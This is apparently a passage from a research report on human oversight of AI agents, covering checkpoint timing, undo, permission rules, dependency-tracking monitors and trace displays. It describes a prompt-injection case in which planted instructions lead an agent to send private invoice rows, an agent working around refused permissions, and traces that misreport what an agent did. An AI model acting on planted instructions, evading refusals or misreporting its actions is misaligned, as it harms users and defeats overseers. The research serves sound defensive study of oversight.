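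Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to interrupt the user. It has four costs, all measured in time: confirming that the work so far is right, diagnosing an error, correcting it, and redoing the steps from the error onwards. If the user last verified step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected remaining time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m*−1)]

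The sum covers every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, and *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time from step *k* to the end if all later checks are in the best places. An algorithm finds those places by working backwards from the last step.

A simplified calculation shows when a checkpoint saves more time than it takes. Zhou and colleagues' image-editing simulation uses 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 seconds to diagnose each step and 10 seconds to redo one. The calculation applies these times to a task of 12 steps with at most one error. It leaves out the first run of the steps and the time spent explaining the correction, because these are the same with or without a checkpoint.

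| First error | Check only at the end | Check after step 6 and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 20 s |
| Step 2 | 136 s | 86 s |
| Step 11 | 73 s | 65 s |

If the agent makes an error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the user spends 10 seconds confirming and 6 diagnosing, waits 110 seconds while the agent redoes 11 steps, and spends another 10 confirming again. With the extra checkpoint, the agent redoes only five steps. The checkpoint saves 50 seconds for any error in the first half and 8 for any error in the second, but adds 10 if there is no error. If the agent gets each step right 91 per cent of the time, the checkpoint saves about 20 seconds on average. At 99 per cent it adds about 5 seconds, and the break-even point is close to 98 per cent.

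Zhou and colleagues tested the full model by having 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model's assumed success rates were 87.5 to 93 per cent per step. Each participant did every kind of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. Each confirmation took 38 per cent less time because people had fewer steps to think about.

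Almost all of the time saved came from early errors, for which checkpoints cut the time by about 29 per cent. They saved about 2 per cent for errors in the middle and added 4.5 per cent for late ones. The simplified calculation can also show added time for late errors if it includes more checkpoints. With checkpoints after steps 3, 6 and 9 as well as at the end, an error at step 11 takes 76 seconds to deal with instead of 73.

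The 13.5 per cent is probably higher than users would see in practice, because every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error, and a checkpoint in an error-free run only takes up time. The baseline, checking at the end, is also not universal. Zhou and colleagues found it to be the norm among nine agents that mostly operate a remote desktop, but Wang and colleagues found approval of single operations in most of the products they surveyed. No participant tried confirming every step, so the experiment cannot show how the checkpoints compare with an ordinary approval screen.

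A checkpoint also differs from an approval because the user inspects steps the agent has already taken. The model assumes that the agent can redo those steps and that people recognise an error when they see one, but in the earlier observations people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. The model also counts only time, so a more reliable agent gets fewer checkpoints. In one simulation of a 16-step task, a success rate of 99 per cent per step left only the check at the end. That is sensible when the agent is filling a shopping basket but not when it is paying a non-refundable deposit. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring compulsory checks before high-stakes actions in future work.

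### Deciding later, and what it costs

The framework suggests two ways to avoid deciding too early: checking unfinished work (progressive evaluation) and making tentative choices (provisionality). Staged execution, in which the agent works in short stretches and shows each result, provides progressive evaluation. It takes more effort and wastes time when nothing is wrong, two drawbacks that He and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measured. The agent also has to stop before any irreversible action, since a check right after the hotel deposit comes too late.

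Green and Blackwell's ideal remedy is to remove the constraint on order. An approval screen could have a "decide later" button, so the agent could look up flights while the deposit is pending. The agent might then run out of work that doesn't depend on the answer, or assume approval and have to discard the results if the reviewer says no. The reviewer would also have a growing list of unanswered requests to remember. No one has tested this on approval screens, and the drawbacks described here for drafts and dry runs are also original analysis.

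Like the professional signwriter's method, a draft lets the reviewer judge the finished result before anything real changes. The agent writes an email without sending it, or reorganises a copy of the shared folder. Someone or something then has to apply the draft, which adds a second stage of work. If colleagues edit the original folder in the meantime, the copy no longer matches it. The reviewer may also have to judge a large change all at once, with any early mistake already built into it.

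A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. For the deletion in the shared folder, it could list all 214 files, but the reviewer would then have to read every name, and the list may be out of date by the time the command runs. Many actions can't be fully rehearsed. A dry run can show the text of an email but not the reply, and if later steps depend on that reply, the agent has to invent one to continue.

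Yan proposes previews for standing rules too. Before saving an "ask" rule, the user would see typical actions it would send back and an estimate of how often it would do so. This would give people some of the information they lacked, but the examples can mislead if the agent later does something different. Previews would also lengthen setup, and Yan's participants had little time to spare. Writing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but the adjusted saving in total time was only 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. A longer period of use would spread the setup time over more actions.

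For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user no longer has to answer every request, but not responding then counts as approval, even if the user has left the room.

Yan also suggests writing rules later. For example, after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule that allows them. This addresses premature commitment because the user would have seen real cases before committing to a rule. But the rule would be only as reliable as the approvals it was based on, and the participants in Yan's rules group had approved two thirds of the overreach they saw.

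## What does it cost to correct a decision or avoid repeating it?

A wrong guess matters less if it is easy to undo. Green and Blackwell think the worst problems come when premature commitment and viscosity occur together. Approval screens can have both repetition viscosity, where the reviewer has to answer essentially the same request many times, and knock-on viscosity, where someone has to repair everything that followed from a mistaken approval. Applying these two terms to approvals is this report's own analysis, and the folder examples below are invented.

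### Forty answers to one question

Suppose the agent tidying the shared folder asks for approval each time it moves an old report to an archive, and makes 40 requests in all. The reviewer has made one decision, that old reports belong in the archive, but has to enter it 40 times. Yan's participants who approved every action took just under 8 seconds per request. At that pace, the 40 answers would take more than five minutes, spread through the reviewer's other work.

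For interactive devices, Green and Blackwell treat viscosity as the work needed to get the device from one state to another. The 40 answers needed to tidy the folder therefore count as viscosity, even if the reviewer is only adding answers and not changing anything. They also note that repetition viscosity is common where a structure exists in the user's mind but not in the system. Here, the reviewer thinks of "old reports" as one group of files, but the software handles 40 separate tool calls.

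The missing group also makes it harder to change a decision. After 25 approvals, the reviewer may remember that the auditors need last year's reports in their original location. The reviewer can't revise those 25 answers together on the screen, so someone has to find the affected files and move them back.

The agent could instead move all 40 files with one command and ask for approval only once. This removes the repetition, but a careless yes would then move 40 files instead of one.

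### One wrong deletion

Suppose the reviewer lets the agent delete a price list that looks out of date but is still in use. Six later steps depend on the deletion.

| Later step | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent removes the list from the folder's index | Put the entry back |
| It links the quotation template to an older list | Restore the link |
| It recalculates a summary sheet with the older prices | Recalculate the sheet |
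| It renumbers the remaining price lists | Renumber them again |
| It writes a report on the cleanup | Correct the report |
| It emails the report to the team | Send a correction |

Correcting one mistaken click takes seven repairs, one to restore the file and six to fix the bad steps that followed. The user can instead go back to the moment before the deletion and redo everything since. If the agent has taken 20 steps after the deletion, going back discards 14 good steps along with the six bad ones, and it doesn't unsend the email.

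In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could return to an earlier step with agents that had to repair their mistakes and carry on. Their software saves an agent's files and working context at every step, so an agent that gets stuck can go back with a note on what went wrong. They continued 50 repeatedly failed runs both ways from the same point. Agents that could rewind completed 30 per cent of the tasks, compared with 8 per cent for those that could not.

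In one of their tasks, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and leave six deliberately damaged test files untouched. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. In the run without rewinding, the agent made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs to the library, and after 26 restarts the agent met only eight. With rewinding, the agent made the same mistake, went back to just before it, kept the repairs and met all ten.

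Across 82 engineering tasks, rewinding raised agents' success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. When the software restored an agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9 per cent, which is worse than with no rewind. An undo button that rolls back only the conversation could therefore do harm. An automatic checker also told these agents which requirement they had failed, which is help a reviewer usually lacks.

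### What the two buttons leave out

Green and Blackwell point out that if you dial a wrong digit on a telephone, you can only cancel the call and start again. A screen with just "Allow" and "Deny" is similar. A reviewer who wants the agent to delete 213 of the 214 files has to refuse the whole request, explain why, wait for a new proposal and read it from the top, since the agent may have changed something else. Once the reviewer clicks "Allow", the buttons disappear, and reversing the decision requires some other tool.

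A refusal can also be ambiguous. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee, who was debugging with Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask first, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said.

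The agent may not have broken any rule. Salerno and colleagues explain that agents look for another way after a refusal, and that users often want them to. But "no" can mean "you are not allowed to read my passwords file" or "don't try anything that needs my password", and a reviewer can express only the narrower meaning with a plain "Deny" button. A reviewer who means the broader one has to refuse each new attempt, which is another case of repetition viscosity. Even that works only if the agent keeps asking.

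One proposal is to let reviewers reject a whole approach. This would help, but the software would have to work out which later actions belong to the rejected approach. For example, rejecting deletion might or might not cover moving files to the bin or overwriting them with empty ones.

The survey also asked what makes people more or less willing to grant a request.

| Answer | Requests or circumstances, with share of respondents |
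|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access (98%); isolated environment (82%); clearly limited scope (81%); trusted tool or vendor (57%); safeguards against risky actions (55%) |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files (69%); a request that doesn't fit the task (67%) |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data (62%); email or other personal information (59%); full administrator rights (56%); deletion (23%) |

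The figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they are better evidence of what people think is important than of what they do. Still, most of the factors concern the situation rather than the command. A reviewer can't tell from a single line of raw text whether the environment is isolated or how far the access extends.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that people also weigh whether an action can be undone. They infer this partly from the caution about deletion and from an interviewee who relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. They recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back, and how. This requires software that can identify which actions are reversible, which isn't simple to determine.

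### What can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes. The folder examples in this table are constructed.

| Class | Meaning | Folder example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changes | Listing old files | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
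| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Buying storage with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can open the folder | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the result | Sending a confidential file to a customer | Never act without a person's authorisation |

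An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded all of it, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The same deletion command can therefore be reversible in a folder with backups but not in one without them.

In Waghmare and Sufi's draft list of 536 tools, 333 are in the "no effect" class, 115 in "irreversible" and only 31 in "restorable". The labels are unreliable, as Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions and agreed with 75, but rated 67 of the tools' effects as harder to undo than the draft label indicated. If prompts used labels like these, some would wrongly show an action as reversible.

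Files and code are the easiest things to restore, provided the software prepares before the agent acts. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in 15 trials based on five scripted failures. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, largely because they ignore files that Git doesn't track, and the agent could not resume its work in any trial. Adding a command that removes untracked files let the agent resume in 12. The researchers' system, Cordon, makes changes in a separate copy and applies them only after a check. It passed all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds.

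Restoring an earlier version exactly can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's small file tests, putting back the saved copy erased any work that another person had added since the agent's edit. Such later edits are normal in a shared folder. A more careful method removed only the agent's changes and kept the other person's, as long as the two had edited different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file alone. The same problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then matched its starting state, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted the undo as a success.

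Undo is much weaker outside the agent's own files. Neither AgentRewind nor Cordon can take back a sent message. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command line run by a language model, notes that a service may allow undo only within a time limit, or reverse a cloud action without refunding the payment. Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can also repeat a payment, which happened in all ten trials with a simulated bank in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The limits of undo are clearest when data has been disclosed, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

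Delaying an action is often better than trying to reverse it. Cordon holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. In the price-list example, it would have held the email to the team, and a reviewer who spotted the mistake in time would not have had to send a correction.

Another approach is to pair each action with a compensating action, such as a booking with a cancellation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead assumes that a tool has no side effects if the software can't find a compensating action. This default seems dangerous, since the tools without one include those whose effects nobody can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown tools as irreversible, which is safer but produces more prompts.

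Most research on long-running agents doesn't deal with undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Bang, Park and colleagues put agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard into faulty states and let them continue. The strongest open model they tested restored the earlier state on its own initiative less than 1 per cent of the time on average. Explicit instructions to go back raised success by about 18 percentage points across the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who wants something undone should say so and then check the result.

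### One rule instead of forty answers

The usual remedy for viscosity is a new abstraction, which on an approval screen is a standing rule. If the agent moves the files with a Python script that calls the ordinary move command, any of three rules could replace the 40 answers about old reports.

| Rule | What else it allows |
|---|---|
| Move reports more than two years old from this folder to the archive | Very little |
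| Run any move command | Overwriting other files, or taking files out of the folder |
| Run any Python program | Nearly anything the user could do, including deleting files and sending data |

At first, the three rules look equally good because each one stops the prompts. The difference appears only when the agent does something else. The broad rules remove the repeated prompts, but nobody then sees the requests that would have shown how much those rules cover. The narrow rule is also the hardest to write, because a rule that matches the text of a command, like "npm test *", can't express how old a file is.

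Many people write over-broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have interpreter rules, which allow any program in a language such as Python and so amount to nearly the same thing. It doesn't say what these two percentages are shares of. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything. If they refer only to the rule-writers, just under half did, or about 24 per cent of active users.

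This is the over-generalised abstraction that Green and Blackwell warn about. They say a good abstraction depends on well-chosen examples and on knowing what to leave out. Someone writing a rule in the middle of a task has many examples of what to allow, because those prompts annoyed them, but few of what to leave out.

Anthropic has partly dealt with this in auto mode, which suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, since these would let commands skip the classifier. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who has forgotten a rule allowing Python may switch to manual approval for more control and then have Python programs run without a prompt.

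Rules also differ in how long they last. Green and Blackwell distinguish transient abstractions, which usually disappear after one use, from persistent ones, which stay until somebody removes them. A single approval for a batch of 40 files is transient, while an "Always allow" rule is persistent. Green and Blackwell also describe "fossils", old settings files that people hesitate to delete in case something still needs them. Allow-rules could pile up in the same way, so that a rule written for one job still approves commands in the next.

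Yan proposes that software suggest rules based on past approvals, but whether those rules match what people want also depends on why they approved. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Others approved requests because they had a deadline. The 40th approval may therefore reflect fatigue rather than preference, and Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves authorise the software to decide the same way in future.

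In 1998, Green and Blackwell had similar doubts about programs that infer an abstraction from examples. They expected a machine without common sense to generalise too far or not far enough. Current models have much more common sense, but a history that consists almost entirely of approvals still contains little information about what the user would refuse.

### Which changes should be hard?

The friction of answering 40 prompts helps only if it makes reviewers think about the action that matters. Green and Blackwell say that viscosity can encourage reflection, and Yan's participants blocked the most overreach when asked about every action. But 40 identical prompts make reviewers stop for harmless moves, and testers in an Anthropic trial caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. People can also avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive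 Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them.

Since Blackwell and Green hold that no dimension is good or bad on its own, a designer should decide how hard each kind of change should be. It should be hard to send, pay, disclose, permanently delete or widen a rule, and easy to refuse, stop the agent, undo its work or narrow a rule. The folder screen does the opposite, because one click deletes 214 files or grants a lasting permission, while repairing one bad deletion takes seven steps.

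Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This friction is well placed because the action can't be reversed and the user does the extra work rarely enough to notice it.

People can't decide every case by reversibility alone, though. Reading a file changes nothing, and nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, yet 62 per cent would never let an agent see sensitive data. Both answers make sense, because the agent may later send what it reads now. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats outgoing calls as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They also point out that an action can cause serious harm before anyone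 makes up for it. A missing price list could lead to a wrong quotation within the hour, even if restoring the file takes milliseconds.

Sorting actions by reversibility may not reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by an older model. The policy would have stopped the runs for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler policy based on whether an action reads or writes. Saving copies of files in advance would have removed only one of those stops.

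A batch approval is therefore probably better than a lasting rule for the 40 old reports. The screen could list all 40 files in one request, let the reviewer untick some, and record where each file came from so that one click could move them back. The reviewer would still have to read the list, and the undo would have to preserve any edits colleagues had made since. But the permission would apply only to that batch, and reversing a mistaken approval would take about as little effort as giving it.

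## Can the reviewer see what an action depends on?

An easy undo helps only if someone notices the mistake. When an agent deletes the wrong file, a colleague will eventually look for it. Other mistakes are harder to notice because the action looks fine and the error happened several steps earlier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who checks all three will probably approve, and the auditor will get the rows the user wanted to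 keep private.

### A file without a history

In the framework's terms, report.csv has a hidden dependency on the raw rows. Green and Blackwell describe one-way links and also local links, which lead only to the next item in a chain. The approval request has both problems. It includes the file's name, but the file contains no reference to its sources. Even if the screen showed that report.csv came from a temporary table, the reviewer still wouldn't know where the table came from.

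In *DCCD*, a position paper on parts of the framework he finds unclear, Green points out that media differ in how much history they preserve. Crossing out a word on paper leaves a mark, while deleting it in a word processor leaves no visible trace. A data file also hides its history, since copied rows look the same as rows that were always there.

Green and Blackwell call the effort of uncovering a dependency its search cost. It grows with the length of the trail, the number of branches and the work of following each link. Suppose an agent builds every file from two earlier ones. A reviewer who traces one file back four steps must check 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 links. This is a hard mental operation, and Green and Blackwell warn that people facing such a search are tempted to "make guesses and hope".

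Some unsafe requests don't need such a search. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the request itself reveals it, as when an agent asks to pay a banned recipient, and cumulative if the reviewer has to connect the request with earlier events. Displaying the recipient in bold would help with the payment but not with report.csv.

### How software can follow the rows

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. For each action, the monitor stores the operation, its exact details, the files or other resources involved, and the effects. It uses these records to draw a graph with three kinds of link: "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to".

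When the agent reads inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits the ancestry of every input:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind *z*. If the agent reads the raw rows into a temporary table and then writes the table to report.csv, the raw rows remain among the sources behind report.csv. The rule is deliberately cautious and counts a source even if the agent copied nothing from it, so that sensitive sources can't silently drop out of the record.

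Ancestry is not enough to identify a violation, because an honest file of totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent derived the file, and Hossain and colleagues have it compare the derivation with the instruction "summary totals only". It then returns one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the record is incomplete for this action. This would apply if the agent had made report.csv with a program whose inputs the monitor couldn't observe.
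- Violation, if the record is complete and the action would break the user's instructions.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

The separate "unknown" verdict keeps the monitor from treating missing evidence as a sign of safety.

In a test with 120 violations, the monitor identified 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Of the 80 cumulative violations, it caught 69. It caught 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without its memory of earlier events. This is good evidence that tracking dependencies helps detect violations, at least when software does the checking.

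The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks with planted instructions. The agents carried out unauthorised actions in 110 of 240 runs without blocking, but in only 13 when the monitor blocked every action it labelled a "violation" or "unknown". Blocking also reduced completed harmless tasks from 214 to 206 out of 240. These results depend on a full record, which real tools may not supply. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and one agent completed 77 per cent of its harmless tasks.

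### The same facts in a different arrangement

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people make better decisions when they can see what an action depends on. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

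The plainest screen had a short description of the action. The next added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. Another added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant ones. It quoted the user's instructions at the top and showed the file's history beside the pending action. It also showed, just above the buttons, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind this statement, but the screen did not show whether the action was a violation.

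| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, on which higher numbers mean more demanding work.

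Most of the improvement came from the extra information in the log. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower when the screen linked the evidence. After adjusting for task type and other factors, the screen with linked evidence had 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Linking probably helps, but the study is too small to rule out that it makes no difference.

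People also decided about 5 seconds faster with the linked screen than with the log, and their workload was about the same. They approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the linked screen and 105 with the log, so they were not simply refusing everything. They answered more comprehension questions correctly with the linked screen (81.7 against 76.7 per cent), though that difference could be due to chance.

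The framework correctly predicts both the benefit and the drawback of visible dependencies. Blackwell and Green say that visible links take up screen space, which increases diffuseness. Here the links also slowed reviewers down. At the median pace, 40 requests would take about 11 minutes with the short description and 22 with the linked screen.

It is less clear that the linked screen worked by revealing hidden dependencies. If it did, it should have helped most with cumulative violations, since local ones require no tracing. But its gains over the log were almost equal. Unsafe approvals fell from 29 to 22 out of 80 for cumulative violations (8.8 percentage points) and from 10 to 7 out of 40 for local ones (7.5 points). Perhaps the layout also made the user's instructions easier to find. The groups are too small to settle this.

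The linked screen did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the log and the same number with linked evidence. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement leaves out too much in such cases. It connects the two ends of the chain, but a reviewer who doubts the connection still has to work out the steps between them. They suggest a small diagram of the file's ancestry or a step-by-step derivation.

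Other researchers have built displays of this kind. *LEDGER* (2026) includes a case study in which a reviewer can trace a finding about air quality back through tables and a plot to the sensor data. A table of missing values sits beside the finding, so the reviewer can check whether the data support it. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs dependencies from ordinary logs, which would let people use such displays with existing agents, but no benchmark exists yet for checking whether the reconstructed links are right.

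Evidence about report.csv is useful only if the agent then sends the file the reviewer approved. Hossain and colleagues' software shows the reviewer the tool, file and recipient from its own record rather than from the agent's description, and checks again if any of these details change after the review. The approval should cover the file's contents as well as its name, because the agent could overwrite report.csv after the approval and before sending it.

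Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, while the software let agents carry out unauthorised actions in about 5 per cent of the runs with planted instructions. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the results are a reason to ask why a person should decide cases that software can identify. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block the clear violations and sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

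### When the process looks reasonable

If a log hides the connections between steps, drawing them seems an obvious remedy. Green and Blackwell give the example of GOTO, a command in older programming languages that makes a program jump to another line. Nothing at that line shows where the jump came from, but a flowchart draws the jump as an arrow, so the reader can see both ends.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried a flowchart and two other displays for Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They had first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use the agent's existing trace, which shows descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts,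 the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some changed their idea of a correct result as they worked. The trace could also be wrong. In a pizza order, it listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the trace.

Green and Blackwell thought wordiness probably has only a slight effect in most situations, but they made an exception for work that relies heavily on memory. Reviewing a trace seems to be that kind of work, because the reader has to remember that the youth price was a guess while reading many later steps in which the agent treats it as a fact.

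The three new displays shortened the trace in different ways:

- The flowchart showed the main actions in order, joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

Twelve participants then judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

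| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The ranking is only suggestive, because the percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each display had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes it easy to see that the steps are in a sensible order, but it can hide an error inside one of them.

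The arrows showed the order of actions, not which facts the answer relied on, so this doesn't show that making dependencies visible is a bad idea. For the aquarium passes, the important dependency was that the final figure relied on the estimated price. The specification display came closer to showing such links because it listed assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

Diagrams can work well for a different activity, answering questions about recorded runs. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's run as a branching tree. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs, half shown as trees and half as ordinary logs. They got 95 per cent of the questions right with the tree, at 44 seconds per question, and 76 per cent with the log, at 100 seconds.

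The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone who knows there is an error is searching for it, and a tree can speed up the search. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to decide whether there was an error at all, which is closer to what a reviewer does before approving an action. The studies also used different agents and displays, so the activity may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, a display that is good for debugging could be poor for approval.

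### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification display with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the supporting text and screenshot.

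This is an improvement on several of the framework's dimensions. The evidence is easier to bring into view, the links are explicit, and readers have less to remember. The marks are also highly role-expressive, since the purpose of a green tick is obvious.

Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

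| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, though the confidence interval includes zero. The gain in accuracy was too small to be meaningful. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old one.

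The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but with the new interface they were about equally sure in both cases. They no longer had the extra doubt that might lead a reviewer to look again or ask a colleague. The size of the effect is very uncertain because people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, and the interval runs from almost nothing to very large.

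The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met it. One participant remarked that the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". The ticks did not show that they depended on the agent's claims. An analyst using the framework could have found this hidden dependency by asking what each tick was based on, but the framework has no term for the false confidence that such a dependency can produce. Error-proneness comes closest, but Green and Blackwell illustrate it with slips such as mistyping a name, not with mistakes that people become more certain about.

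Green's position paper helps to explain the gap. He describes hidden dependencies as purely structural, with very little cognitive content. The term is useful for identifying a missing link, but not for predicting what a reader will believe once the link appears. Green also says that the framework barely covers layers, where the output of one notation becomes the input to another. A checklist is a layer on top of a trace, which is a layer on top of what the agent did, so a false entry in the trace can become a ticked item in the checklist.

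A tidy summary doesn't have to cause false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with linked evidence than with the log. The statements in that study came from an independent record and were always correct, while some of the ticks were false. Perhaps people simply trust a clear summary, which helps them if it is correct but misleads them otherwise. Hossain and colleagues did not test incorrect statements and recommend that future studies do.

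Reviewers' own opinions are weak evidence that a display works. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a workspace that links an agent's decisions to its goals and results. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better than with an ordinary chat workspace, and with much less effort. That is useful when a run produces over a hundred reports. But people using Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface also felt more confident, yet still accepted just as many wrong answers.

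The framework did predict a smaller problem with the new interface. When participants selected an item, the interface hid the annotations for all the others, and one participant complained about this. The spreadsheet commands that highlight dependencies share this drawback.

An approval screen could reduce the risk of false confidence by showing where each claim comes from. If the claim is that report.csv "contains totals only", it should look different depending on whether the software has checked the file or is repeating the agent's description. If nobody has checked the claim, the screen should mark it as unchecked. Designers should also test the screen with a false claim to find out whether reviewers open the evidence before they approve.

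## Why do reviewers approve without reading?

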